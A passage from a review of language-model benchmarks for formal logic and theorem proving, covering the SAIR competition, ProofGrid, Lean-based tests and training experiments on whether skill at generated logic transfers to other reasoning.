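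The best prompt has the model check whether the hypothesis allows only one element, then gives it small operation tables to try as counterexamples. The paper describes the check as looking for a variable that appears exactly once on one side, which is too broad. In x = x ◇ y, the variable y appears exactly once on the right, but the operation that returns its left-hand input satisfies this law on a set of any size. If the prompt uses the same wording, it could lead the model to answer "true" incorrectly.

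The gain of almost 20 points disappeared on SAIR's official benchmark, where the same prompt scored 55.5% on hard3. That is 0.8 points below the 56.3% in Cázares's table for the model without a cheat sheet. Cázares's text has the prompt 4.3 points below the baseline, which would fit the 59.75% from Cázares's own test.

Cázares attributes the drop to a different mix of problems and reports that the official run used 20 problems, but no number of correct answers out of 20 gives 55.5%. The score does match 222 out of 400, and hard3 has 400 problems. If the organisers ran the whole set, the problems were the same and something else caused the drop, such as the model's settings or the way the equations were inserted into the prompt. In one early local run, a formatting error kept the equations from reaching the model, which scored a similar 56%.

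Another model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 50% when it could write at most 2,048 tokens and 85% with the same prompt and a limit of 8,192. At the lower limit, it ran out of tokens while looking for a counterexample and defaulted to "true". One prompt of 4,306 bytes made Llama 3.3 70B answer "false" every time.

Contestants' prompts often worked on one set of problems and not on another. These are official scores for gpt-oss-120b:

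| Prompt | hard2 | hard3 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score on hard2 | 99.0% | 56.3% |
| Highest score on hard3 | 51.0% | 81.3% |
| Best on both together | 83.0% | 70.8% |
| Decision tree based on the form of the first equation | 80.0% | 59.0% |
| Cázares's best prompt in local tests | 48.0% | 55.5% |
| The version before it | 41.0% | 65.3% |

The contestant with the highest hard3 score named the prompt "hard3_overfitted". The 99.0% on hard2 may also come more from fitting the public problems than from a general method. Hard2 has 200 problems, so a 10-kilobyte sheet has room for about 50 bytes per problem, more than enough to record the answers.

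The decision tree has no mathematical content. It uses five features of the first equation, such as the number of variables and how deeply the operations are nested, and the description mentions no use of the second equation. A score of 80% from so little information shows that the labels in hard2 are easy to guess from surface cues. Cázares also takes the score as evidence that models recognise patterns instead of deriving answers. But the prompt specified which patterns to use, so the score is weak evidence of what the model does without such instructions.

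The competition had 1,007 participants, but Cázares's analysis covers only the 52 who chose to share their submissions by the deadline. After SAIR published the full leaderboard, Tao (2026) wrote in *Modular Arithmetic Challenge* that the stage had produced several effective cheat sheets that guess the answers "to reasonable accuracy".

### Stage 2: the solver has to prove it

In Stage 2, contestants' programs had to return Lean certificates. The SAIR Foundation drew the final problems from a set it had held back, which included laws that use the operation five times. There are 57,882 such laws, and the original project did not cover the implications between them, so contestants could not look up the answers.

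Rózsa, one of the programs, first tries small tables and direct uses of the hypothesis, then alternates between longer searches for a proof and for a counterexample. It solved 199 of the 200 problems and tied for sixth place on the main leaderboard for solvers that take one problem at a time. If the ranking goes by the number of problems solved, at least five other programs solved all 200.

The program could also call gpt-oss-120b for a proof or a table if its own searches failed. Nobody outside the competition knows whether it did so in the official run, because the public record has no log of calls to the model. The fallback probably made no difference to the score, because in a local rerun with the language model switched off, Rózsa solved the same 199 problems and missed the same one.

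The rerun took a median of 2.8 seconds per problem, and half of the certificates were no longer than 255 bytes. All 100 counterexamples were finite:

| Elements in the counterexample | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 29 | 3 | 45 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Trying every table with two or three elements would have been enough for 32 of these. There are about 4.3 billion tables with four elements, so for larger sizes Rózsa mostly looks at operations that a short formula can describe.

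The problem Rózsa missed is whether x = (y ◇ ((z ◇ x) ◇ z)) ◇ (y ◇ x) implies x = (y ◇ z) ◇ ((x ◇ (w ◇ z)) ◇ x). It stopped after about three minutes of its allotted hour because each of its searches has its own limit. It spent 25 seconds of that time trying to prove that the operation always returns its right-hand input, which would have settled the question. That attempt could not succeed because, on the set {0, 1}, the operation a ◇ b = 1 − b satisfies the hypothesis but does not return its right-hand input.

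Rózsa's accepted answers were 99 "true" and 100 "false". If the organisers used equal numbers of each, the missing answer is "true". That guess would have earned the point in Stage 1, but Stage 2 gives no credit for an answer without a proof.

### What near-perfect search says about the test

Language models had little role in Stage 2. Theorem provers and searches for finite counterexamples had produced most of the labels in the original project, and the contestants put similar methods into one Python file. A high score therefore reflects efficient search, even on a leaderboard labeled gpt-oss-120b.

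The same problems can still be a good test for a model without a search program. Asking a person to multiply two large numbers on paper still shows whether they can do it, even though calculators multiply perfectly. For the SAIR problems, such a test would ask the model alone for a proof or a counterexample. Stage 1 excluded search programs but asked only for a guess. Stage 2, which allowed them, asked for certificates.

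The score of 199 also depends on which problems the organisers chose. *Rózsa* reports two further tests. The first has 200 true implications where getting from one law to the other takes at least 15 known theorems from the project's records. The solver proved 197 of them, 58 with its quick early methods. So a problem with a long route through known theorems doesn't necessarily need a long proof, much as a problem built around a five-step proof may also have a shorter one.

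The second test has 821 false implications. For 819 of them, every counterexample is infinite, and for the other two, nobody knew of a finite one at the time. Rózsa solved only 147 (17.9%). All of its answers use one infinite magma or its mirror image, and they cover six of the test's 110 hypotheses.

Problems like these are very rare in the original collection. Only 820 of about 13.9 million false implications have no finite counterexample, so a random sample of 100 false implications has about a 0.6% chance of including one. Deliberately including more of them would make a test much harder for programs like Rózsa. But the answers for the original 4,694 laws are public, and a single new infinite construction can settle dozens of problems at once. In Rózsa's results, four of the hypotheses account for 143 of the 147 solved problems.

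## How do current models score, and where do they fail?

By early 2026, the best language models could prove almost all short, machine-generated problems in propositional logic, but they still made many mistakes with proofs hundreds of lines long. The most detailed evidence comes from ProofGrid, by Arkoudas and Batzoglou, which has 15 tasks. Its main comparison covers 24 models released between late 2024 and early 2026. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores do not show the limits of today's models.

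### Short proofs

Besides writing proofs, checking them and filling gaps, ProofGrid includes a task called proof masking. A program hides parts of a correct proof, and the model has to restore them. Suppose premise-1 is A → B and the proof contains this line:

```
B BY mp on premise-1, A
```

With three parts hidden, it becomes:

```
MASK1 BY MASK2 on premise-1, MASK3
```

The hidden rule could be modus ponens or modus tollens, which derives ¬A from ¬B. The model has to use the rest of the proof to work out which one fits. Any restoration that gives a correct proof counts, even if it differs from the original.

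These are the scores of nine of the 24 models on the simplest version of three tasks:

| Model | Writing, strict checker | Writing, tolerant checker | Checking | Masking, tolerant checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% | 94% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% | 92% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% | 92% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% | 90% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 92% | 86% | 79% |
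| o3 | 53% | 80% | 82% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 26% | 49% | 45% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 35% | 47% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% | 23% | 5% |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou use three of these models to show how well ProofGrid separates strong models from weak ones. On MATH 500, a set of mathematics questions with short final answers, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all score between 87% and 92%. On ProofGrid's simplest writing task, they score 35%, 49% and 94% respectively under tolerant checking. Under strict checking, DeepSeek's lead over GPT-4.1 shrinks from 14 points to three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

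Across all 24 models, the average difference between two models is 34 points for writing, 27 for checking and 38 for masking. Including older models makes these averages larger. The top three models are within one point of each other on the tolerant writing score, so this task can no longer rank the best models.

In the checking task, half of the 300 proofs contain an error. The model has to find the first error and identify its type, which makes guessing much less useful. GPT-4o scored 51% when it only had to judge whether each proof was correct, but 23% on the full task. Some weak models gave the same answer for most proofs. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300, and Llama 3.1 405B accepted 84% of them.

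Masking is hard for weaker models partly because one wrong part makes the whole answer wrong. A model that restores each part correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would fully restore a proof with 60 hidden parts only about 55% of the time. GPT-4o often answered that no restoration was possible. It did so for 222 of the 300 proofs, although all 300 had one.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

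A percentage score gives an easy problem the same weight as a hard one. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, instead estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each problem together. In the version that Arkoudas and Batzoglou use, the probability that a model solves a problem is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, and a is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, the probability is 88% for a problem with a = 2, but only 62% for one with a = 0.5.

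A program estimates these values by finding the ones that best explain which models solved which problems. The estimates also show the ability levels at which a task is informative. A problem is most useful for measuring models whose ability is close to its difficulty, because its outcome is hardest to predict for them. A problem that every model solves provides almost no information about which model is best.

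The estimates describe each model relative to the others in the comparison. The difficulty estimates might change with a different group, because the comparison includes only 24 models and many of them come from the same few developers.

### Good plans and faulty proofs

Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that models are considerably better at planning a proof than at writing it out correctly. Their main evidence is the difference between the strict and tolerant scores. This difference is largest for models in the middle of the ranking, such as DeepSeek-R1-0528, whose tolerant score is 39 points higher. It is only five points for GPT-4o, which rarely finds a proof that small repairs could make correct, and six for Claude Opus 4.5, which makes few small mistakes.

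GPT-5.2 made a typical mistake on a very easy problem, proving A ∧ B from the premises B ↔ A ("B if and only if A") and B. The proof needs to get B → A from the first premise, use it to derive A, and combine A with B. GPT-5.2 had the right plan but used the rule `right-iff`, which gives A → B, and named the result "B-implies-A". The prompt explained the rule and included examples of its use.

Some plans were wrong too. One problem has these premises, and the goal is A ∧ C:

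1. (B ↔ C) → (C ∧ (B ∨ ¬A))
2. B → A
3. A → ¬(B → ¬C)
4. (A → B) ∧ (¬C ∨ A)

The key step is to prove A by contradiction. If A were false, B would be false by premise 2, and C would be false by premise 4. B and C would then have the same truth value, so C would be true by premise 1, contradicting premise 4's result. A is therefore true, and C follows by premise 3.

GPT-5 planned to get A from ¬C ∨ A by considering the two cases. The second case is trivial, but in the first it assumed ¬C and stated A without proving it. Most of its plan was about deriving C from A, which is the easy part.

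Arkoudas and Batzoglou did not count how many plans were sound, because that would have meant reading them all or using another model as a judge. Some plans were also too vague to be right or wrong, such as one from DeepSeek-V3 that amounted to "use proof by contradiction". The tolerant score is therefore better evidence of planning ability than the models' own descriptions of their plans, though it could still be too low because the checker penalizes some minor mistakes.

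### Proofs of several hundred lines

Four of the 15 tasks are challenge versions: harder checking, masking and gap-filling tasks, and one proof-writing task. Arkoudas and Batzoglou say no model currently solves these, meaning that no model comes close to a perfect score.

The checking challenge has 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, with temporary assumptions nested about five deep on average. Only nine of the proofs contain an error. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave it to four of the strongest models of early 2026:

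| Model | Full task | Correct or incorrect only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 48% |

A program that accepted every proof would judge 82% of them correctly. The models did worse because they rejected many correct proofs. GPT-5.4 misjudged 26 proofs, of which at most nine were faulty, so it rejected at least 17 correct ones.

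A very small error rate per line could explain this. If a model wrongly rejects one correct line in 1,000, it will accept a correct 29-line proof (the median length in the ordinary task) 97% of the time, but a correct 839-line proof (the average length in the challenge) only 43% of the time. The models may therefore have been about as reliable on each line as in the ordinary task, though the deeper nesting probably also made the lines harder to check.

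The models' rankings varied by task. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on the checking challenge but lowest of the four on masking and gap-filling. GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.2 on those two tasks but 20 points lower on checking. Each score is based on 50 proofs and has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the exact order is uncertain.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also asked the models to report their confidence in their answers to gap-filling problems about equations. Many were overconfident, so keeping only high-confidence answers would not reliably remove the wrong ones.

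### Contradicting their own proofs

Arkoudas and Batzoglou use the term epistemic instability for conflicts between a model's judgments, such as rejecting a step that it used in its own proof. For example, a model might derive A from A → B and B in a proof, but correctly answer "no" when asked separately whether A follows from those premises.

The Epistemic Stability Index measures how consistent a model's judgments are across related tasks, for instance by comparing the steps in its proofs with its separate answers about what follows from what. On this measure, even top models that did well on the individual tasks were highly unstable.

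Models were also inconsistent within the checking task. GPT-5 rejected a proof that used De Morgan's law to go from ¬(¬A ∧ C) to A ∨ ¬C. Its stated reason was that the law gives ¬¬A ∨ ¬C, and that removing the double negation takes another step. But it accepted another proof that went from ¬(¬B ∧ A) to B ∨ ¬A, which skips the same step. Both inferences are logically valid, but GPT-5 was inconsistent about whether De Morgan's law allows them in a single step.

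Some of this inconsistency may be random, since a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. A model that can recognise a bad step could in principle correct its proofs by checking each step separately. However, models sometimes reject their own correct proofs, so this checking would also introduce some errors.

### Correct steps but no proof

In *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that models from early 2025 handled single steps well but could not plan a whole proof. A program creates the problems by filling in templates to produce a Lean theorem and a matching English description.

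One type of problem is about Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. The model has to prove that a machine with up to four states eventually halts, or that it never does. The generator can label these problems because mathematicians know that a machine this small runs for at most 107 steps if it halts, so one that runs longer will never halt.

The other type asks for a proof that two expressions mixing arithmetic with operations on binary digits are always equal. A simple example is

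x + y = (x ⊕ y) + 2(x ∧ y).

Here ⊕ gives 1 wherever the binary digits of x and y differ, and ∧ gives 1 wherever both are 1. For 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), x ⊕ y is 2 and x ∧ y is 1, so the right side is 2 + 2 = 4. The generator can reduce any of the simpler, linear equations to a standard form with four coefficients on each side and compare the coefficients.

Each model had 16 attempts per problem:

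| Model | Turing machines (200 problems) | Linear equations, with a list of useful lemmas (100 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671 billion parameters | 57.5% | 12% |
| QwQ-32B | 49.0% | 0% |
| o3 | 34.0% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.5% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 27.0% | 2% |
| Kimina-Prover, 7 billion parameters | 0% | 1% |

No model solved any of the 40 nonlinear equations. The 16 attempts probably helped some models more than others. Zhang and colleagues set the open models to always choose the most likely next token, so those models' attempts should have been nearly identical.

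Zhang and colleagues also split the proofs of ten linear equations into 356 single steps and asked two models to choose the right lemma for each. o4-mini got 352 right (98.9%). At that rate, it would have about a 67% chance of getting every step of an average proof right, but given the same lemmas, it solved only 2% of the full problems. The single-step task shows the equation before and after the step, so the model doesn't have to choose the next equation, as it does about 36 times in an average full proof.

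DeepSeek-Prover-V2 got only 258 of the single steps right, yet it solved six times as many full problems. Its successful proofs suggest that it did so by relying on automatic tactics. Zhang and colleagues wanted to exclude tactics that call a SAT solver, but both of the successful equation proofs they show use `bv_decide`, which calls one. In one of them, the model stated a long list of lemmas and never used them. Its 12% score is therefore weak evidence that the model could work through the algebra itself.

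The two diagnoses are compatible because the tasks differ. ProofGrid's simplest problems usually have three letters and an unfamiliar notation, so finding a plan is fairly easy and writing it down exactly is harder. The equations need dozens of rewriting steps, and many possible steps lead nowhere. Arkoudas and Batzoglou likewise found that models did much worse on the harder ProofGrid tasks, which require keeping track of how a problem's many parts fit together.

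### Deeper proofs after special training

A model might fail at long proofs only because it was trained on too few of them. In *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?*, Xia, Atrey and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models on 9,000 generated proofs, 3,000 each at depths 7, 10 and 13.

Their logic has only one connective, →, and one rule, modus ponens. It also has two axioms, in which A, B and C can be any formulas:

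- A → (B → A)
- (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

Proofs in this system are long even for simple facts. Proving p → r from p → q and q → r takes seven lines:

```
1. (q → r) → (p → (q → r))                      first axiom
2. q → r                                        assumption
3. p → (q → r)                                  from 1 and 2
4. (p → (q → r)) → ((p → q) → (p → r))          second axiom
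5. (p → q) → (p → r)                            from 4 and 3
6. p → q                                        assumption
7. p → r                                        from 5 and 6
```

Xia and colleagues propose four tests of whether a model has learned to reason, none of which requires examining its internals. The model should still succeed when longer formulas replace the letters, when proofs are deeper than those it trained on, and when problems have more variables. It should also be able to find different proofs of the same statement. A program checks every step, so a proof can differ from the one the generator used.

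| Model | Depth 7 | Depth 10 | Depth 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with examples in the prompt | 67% | 48% | 26% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, trained | 78% | 40% | 28% |
| The same model, trained with varied formulas | 98% | 66% | 32% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, trained with varied formulas | 54% | 30% | 4% |

Replacing letters with random formulas during training helped the larger model a lot at depths 7 and 10. Without special training, both Llama models scored about zero.

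Accuracy fell sharply even at depths that were in the training data, so unfamiliar depth does not explain the drop. Each step apparently gets harder as the proof gets deeper, because the drop is too large to come only from having more steps. If the trained 8-billion-parameter model made errors at a constant rate per step, its 98% accuracy at depth 7 would imply about 96% at depth 13, but it scored 32%. These are small models from 2024, and there were only 50 test problems at each depth, so the result is weak evidence of how larger models would respond to the same training.

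### Answering "unknown" too often

QMFOL, by Zheng and colleagues, also compares the same model with and without reasoning. GPT-5.4, an early 2026 model, scored 97.4% with high reasoning effort and 60.3% with reasoning turned off. Without reasoning, it recognised only 11.9% of the conclusions that contradict the premises and labelled 87.7% of them unknown.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 80.0% even when allowed to reason, and it answered "unknown" for 30.0% of the conclusions that the premises contradicted. Zheng and colleagues think models usually reason forward from the premises and answer "unknown" when they reach neither the conclusion nor a contradiction. The same approach lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on problems with many mandatory steps.

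Models made the opposite mistake when they used outside knowledge. In one problem, a premise says that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the question is whether no natural number is a Mersenne number. The recorded answer is "unknown". DeepSeek-V3.2 answered "true" because Mersenne numbers are one less than a power of two and therefore odd. That answer is wrong if "Mersenne number" is an arbitrary label, but giving the term its usual meaning is a reasonable way to read the English.

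### Human-written Lean problems in late 2026

On 29 October 2026, four systems had perfect scores on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), which has a private set of 100 Lean problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level. Experts wrote the formal statements, and a second review checked them. These are some of the scores:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, AlephProver | 100% |
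| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5 | 99% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 91% |
| Aristotle | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026 preview) | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 16% |

General-purpose models now match the best specialised prover. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost an average of $0.56 per problem, compared with $9.35 for AlephProver. AlephProver initially scored 99% with a limit of $75 per problem. It solved the last problem, in algebraic geometry, only after Vals AI raised the limit to $500, and that proof cost $113.

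Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the short generated problems in ProofGrid's simplest writing task and in QMFOL, but only 26% on ProofBench, where models must prove graduate-level theorems in Lean. Models released later in 2026 reached 100% on the same ProofBench problems, so they may no longer have trouble with ProofGrid's challenge tasks. But ProofBench doesn't show that they can do those tasks, because it doesn't require a model to check an 800-line proof unaided. Models get up to 40 turns, in which they can search Lean's mathematics library and run code to test parts of a proof.

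A low score on ProofBench may have little to do with a model's mathematical ability. Nearly all the proofs DeepSeek V4 submitted were correct, but it usually ran out of turns before submitting one. The specialised systems also work under different conditions. Aristotle searched the web on 60 of the 100 problems, and Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, omits Aristotle from its chart.

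Lean's public leaderboard, lean-eval, has much harder problems. The organisers meant most of them to be too hard for public models at launch. As of December 2026, Axiom Prover ranks first, with 264 problems solved. The solved problems include Milnor's theorem that some seven-dimensional spaces have the shape of a sphere but a different smooth structure, and the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which is about sets that contain a line segment in every direction. Because contestants can use any method, the score doesn't measure how well a language model reasons by itself. The problem set is also biased against one contestant, Aristotle, because the organisers usually dropped any problem it could solve with a single query.

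## Does success on generated logic carry over to other reasoning?

Success on generated logic could carry over in two senses. Models that do well on it might also reason well about other things, which can be tested by comparing how models rank on each. Or practice on generated logic might improve a model's other reasoning, which can be tested with a training experiment. One can be true without the other. For example, children with large vocabularies tend to be good at arithmetic, but teaching them more words may not improve their arithmetic.

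### Do the same models do well elsewhere?

The most striking evidence on rankings comes from o4-mini, which scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, slightly ahead of o3. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that it consistently ranked in the bottom half of ProofGrid's 24 models, often with less than half of o3's score. They think this fits the experience of users who find that impressive benchmark numbers don't translate into good work on tasks that need reasoning, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

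ProofGrid may measure a partly separate skill from the AIME, rather than the same reasoning with less help from memorised technique. o4-mini also did well on FrontierMath, a set of original research-level problems written by mathematicians. In September 2025 it was second only to GPT-5 on the easier tiers, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, both of which do far better than o4-mini on ProofGrid. It could hardly have memorised the answers to new problems, although it could have used a lot of learned mathematics to find them. So o4-mini may reason well when it knows the subject and poorly when it has only bare symbols and a new notation.

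Two experiments would help explain why o4-mini does better on AIME than on ProofGrid. One is to give it the ProofGrid problems in a notation it knows well. If it then solved them, that would mean notation was the obstacle. The other is to ask it for full proofs of its AIME answers, since failure there would mean its reasoning is weaker than its AIME score suggests.

Rankings on different logic tests tend to agree. Qi and colleagues tested seven models on the machine-generated ProverQA and the human-written FOLIO. When the models reasoned step by step, the correlation between their average ProverQA scores and their FOLIO scores was .89. Much of that correlation comes from two small models that did badly on both tests. Among the five larger models it is .51, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o came second on ProverQA and fifth on FOLIO, but the FOLIO percentages are consistent with a 140-question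 test, which would give each score a margin of error of about seven points.

Even a high correlation across many models would be hard to interpret, because larger and newer models do better at almost everything, including trivia. Suppose that scores on generated logic and on some other kind of reasoning have a correlation of .8, and that each has a correlation of .85 with a test of factual knowledge. The correlation that remains after accounting for knowledge is

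(.8 − .85 × .85) / (1 − .85²) ≈ .28.

If each had a correlation of only .5 with knowledge, the remaining correlation would be .73. The first result would suggest that logic tests mostly reflect a model's overall capability, and the second that they measure something other reasoning also needs.

A study that could tell these apart would need many models. With 24 independent models, the 95% interval for a remaining correlation of .28 runs from about −.15 to .62, and models from the same developer aren't really independent. The study should also use the same answer format in both tests. In people, tests of abstract reasoning predict performance on many other mental tasks, which is why psychologists take fluid intelligence seriously as a general ability, but nobody has yet shown that the same is true of language models.

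### Training that helped

Training experiments give more direct evidence. Morishita and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on 100,000 FLD×2 problems, about 0.1 billion tokens of text. The model received the facts and the hypothesis and learned to write the proof and the answer. Across 31 benchmarks that did not include the training collections, the average score of the version with 70 billion parameters rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. The version with 8 billion went from 47.9% to 52.0%. The gains for the larger model varied by subject:

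| Benchmarks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 57.4% | 66.1% |
| Mathematics | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Programming | 46.2% | 52.4% |
| Whether one everyday text supports or contradicts another | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| Others, mostly knowledge and common sense | 67.7% | 68.5% |

Extra training alone doesn't explain these gains, because training on the same number of problems from PARARULE-Plus, a simpler generated collection, raised the larger model's average by only 0.4 points. But some of the improvement may have been in how the model presented its answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks, its score with step-by-step reasoning rose by 10.7 points when the prompt contained no worked examples, but by only 1.5 when it contained three. Worked examples show a model how to set out an answer, so a model that has learned this in training gains less from them. The larger model also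 had less room to improve with the examples, since it already scored 82.1%.

Morishita and colleagues were surprised to see gains in abduction, which means working out what would explain an observation. The score rose from 84.0% to 95.7% on AbductionRules, where the problems include the rules, but only from 85.4% to 85.5% on ART, which tests commonsense explanations of everyday events.

FLD×2 is full of made-up facts, so Morishita and colleagues used a training method that discourages large changes to the model's original parameters. Models trained without it did worse than they had before the training, probably because the made-up facts had displaced real knowledge.

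Qi and colleagues also found gains, but they tested only logic. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on new ProverQA problems raised its score by 8.8 points on ProofWriter, 8.8 on ProntoQA and 5.0 on FOLIO, or seven more correct answers out of 140 on FOLIO. Training on ProofWriter instead lowered the FOLIO score by 13.6 points but raised the ProntoQA score by 12.4, perhaps because the English in both ProofWriter and ProntoQA is generated from templates. Training on FOLIO lowered the scores on all the other tests.

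Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, also trained models on ProverQA, but used a solver to check each step. A model could build on a conclusion only if the solver had confirmed it, and only the steps that led to a correct answer earned credit for it. This improved accuracy on FOLIO and ProofWriter too, for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some of the FOLIO problems needed rules for "all" and "some" that the training had not covered.

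A fourth result is weaker than it looks. *Rosetta-PL* (Baek, Esua-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on up to 25,214 labelled Lean statements rewritten in an invented notation. Accuracy stopped improving at around 20,000 examples. On 200 statements from MiniF2F, the model scored 97.56% in the invented notation and 99.89% in Lean, which the fine-tuning had not used. But MiniF2F is a collection of theorems to prove, so its statements are meant to be true. If *Rosetta-PL* used them unchanged, a model that always answered "true" would score close to 100%.

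### Training that did not help

Marchiafava, Sen and Moua (2025), in *Synthetically generated proofs in Propositional Logic and Language Model reasoning performance*, found no general gain. They paired random propositional formulas that used at most four letters, and ran the prover E until they had 10,000 pairs in which the first formula implied the second. They then turned E's proofs into English and fine-tuned two Qwen2 models on them:

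| Benchmark | 7 billion parameters, before → after | 1.5 billion parameters, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic in words) | 80.1% → 78.1% | 43.3% → 22.4% |
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 67.5% → 67.0% | 41.1% → 38.5% |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code does) | 37.9% → 36.9% | 9.9% → 11.3% |
| ZebraLogic (grid puzzles) | 8.4% → 7.1% | 2.8% → 1.4% |

The changes in the larger model are small enough to be chance, but the smaller model lost almost half of its GSM8K score.

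Marchiafava and colleagues conclude that getting better at propositional proofs does not improve reasoning in general. Their experiment does not quite establish this, because they report no test of whether the models had become better at proofs, and models that learned little would have had little to transfer. The training examples also included only conclusions that followed from their premises, so the models never practised recognising one that did not. Such practice seems to matter, since the smaller Llama's average gain fell from 4.1 points to 2.7 when Morishita and colleagues left the distractors out of FLD×2.

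### Imitation and reward

An experiment that compares training methods on the same problems helps explain the disagreement. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated problems with four possible conclusions, exactly one of which followed from the facts. They trained Qwen3-4B on these problems in several ways. In one, the model imitated correct proofs, while the others used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the responses that earn a reward more likely.

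| Training | New generated problems | Average of eight mathematics and science benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| Imitating correct proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% |
| Reward for the correct answer | 90.3% | 55.7% |
| Reward for the right format only | 37.4% | 49.4% |
| Random reward | 32.2% | 48.1% |

Imitation gave the best result on generated logic but by far the worst on everything else. A model can score 97% on new logic problems but be much worse at mathematics than when it scored 34% on logic. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to forgetting. Marchiafava and colleagues also had their models imitate proofs, so the same thing may have happened to their smaller model. Morishita and colleagues used imitation too, but with protection against forgetting.

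Two other papers fit this pattern. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a GSM8K score of .83 before training on counterexamples, .82 after imitation alone and .88 after reinforcement learning. *ReSyn* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning on a wide range of generated tasks that included no mathematics data.

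It is less clear what the rewarded model learned. Its answers grew from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600, while the model that imitated proofs wrote very short answers. Longer reasoning helps with most difficult problems, so some of the transfer may have come from reasoning at length and not from learning logic. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the Qwen3 models' "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning, so the reward may partly have restored an ability the model already had. A useful comparison would be to reward the model on a task without logic until its answers grew just as long.

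The type of logic did make a difference. After about 100 training steps, problems that used only "if … then" had raised the benchmark average by 2.3 points, compared with 6.3 for problems that also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all". With deeper problems and 414 steps, the gain from the richer logic reached 10.7 points. Richer problems probably also require longer answers, so these results do not fully separate the two explanations. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), how far reinforcement learning transfers beyond its training subject is still actively debated.

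### Which generated problems transfer best?

Juran and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of generated data by fine-tuning small models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, on 3,000 problems at a time. They trained each model to choose one of the three usual labels without writing any reasoning, then tested it on eight other sets of logic problems. Their main score ignores the undetermined problems and records which of the other two labels the model prefers, so a model cannot raise it by changing how often it answers "undetermined".

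Juran and colleagues tested whether problems that need all their steps are better practice than problems with shortcuts. They compared two training sets whose planted proofs averaged 5.8 steps. Every step was mandatory in one set, but an average of only 2.5 were in the other. The negations misled them at first, but after balancing these they found no clear difference on any of the eight tests over 14 training runs.

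Training only on deep problems hurt performance. A model trained on problems with at least eight mandatory steps labeled 53% of FLD×2's provable and refutable problems undetermined, compared with 2% for a model trained on problems with one to three steps. When the first model did choose between provable and refutable, it was right 68% of the time, slightly more often than the second. Training on deep problems had therefore made it too likely to label problems undetermined, but no worse at telling a proof from a refutation. Adding short problems to the training set prevented this.

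The best results came from mixing nine types of problem. They included derivations of different depths, modal logic (the logic of necessity and possibility) and questions about whether a formula holds in a given Kripke model. Juran and colleagues compared this mixture with an equal number of problems made in the style of FLD×2. These are the scores on seven of the tests, with equal parts of each type in the mixture:

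| Test | Mixture, 0.6B model | FLD×2 style, 0.6B model | Mixture, 8B model | FLD×2 style, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 65% | 62% | 87% | 85% |
| FLD×2 | 63% | 59% | 74% | 72% |
| ProverQA | 60% | 55% | 79% | 77% |
| ModalBench | 61% | 58% | 75% | 69% |
| QMLTP | 69% | 58% | 91% | 90% |
| TPTP | 72% | 77% | 86% | 86% |
| ProofWriter | 78% | 94% | 78% | 87% |

A model can guess most of ProofWriter's answers from negation alone, so the mixture's low score there may partly reflect less reliance on that cue. The other differences are mostly a few points and largely disappeared for SmolLM2-1.7B, a model from another developer.

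The advantage apparently came from the variety of problems rather than the guarantee that every step was necessary. Juran and colleagues replaced the certified derivations with ordinary forward-generated ones in a version of the mixture with proportions tuned for transfer, and accuracy did not clearly change on any test.

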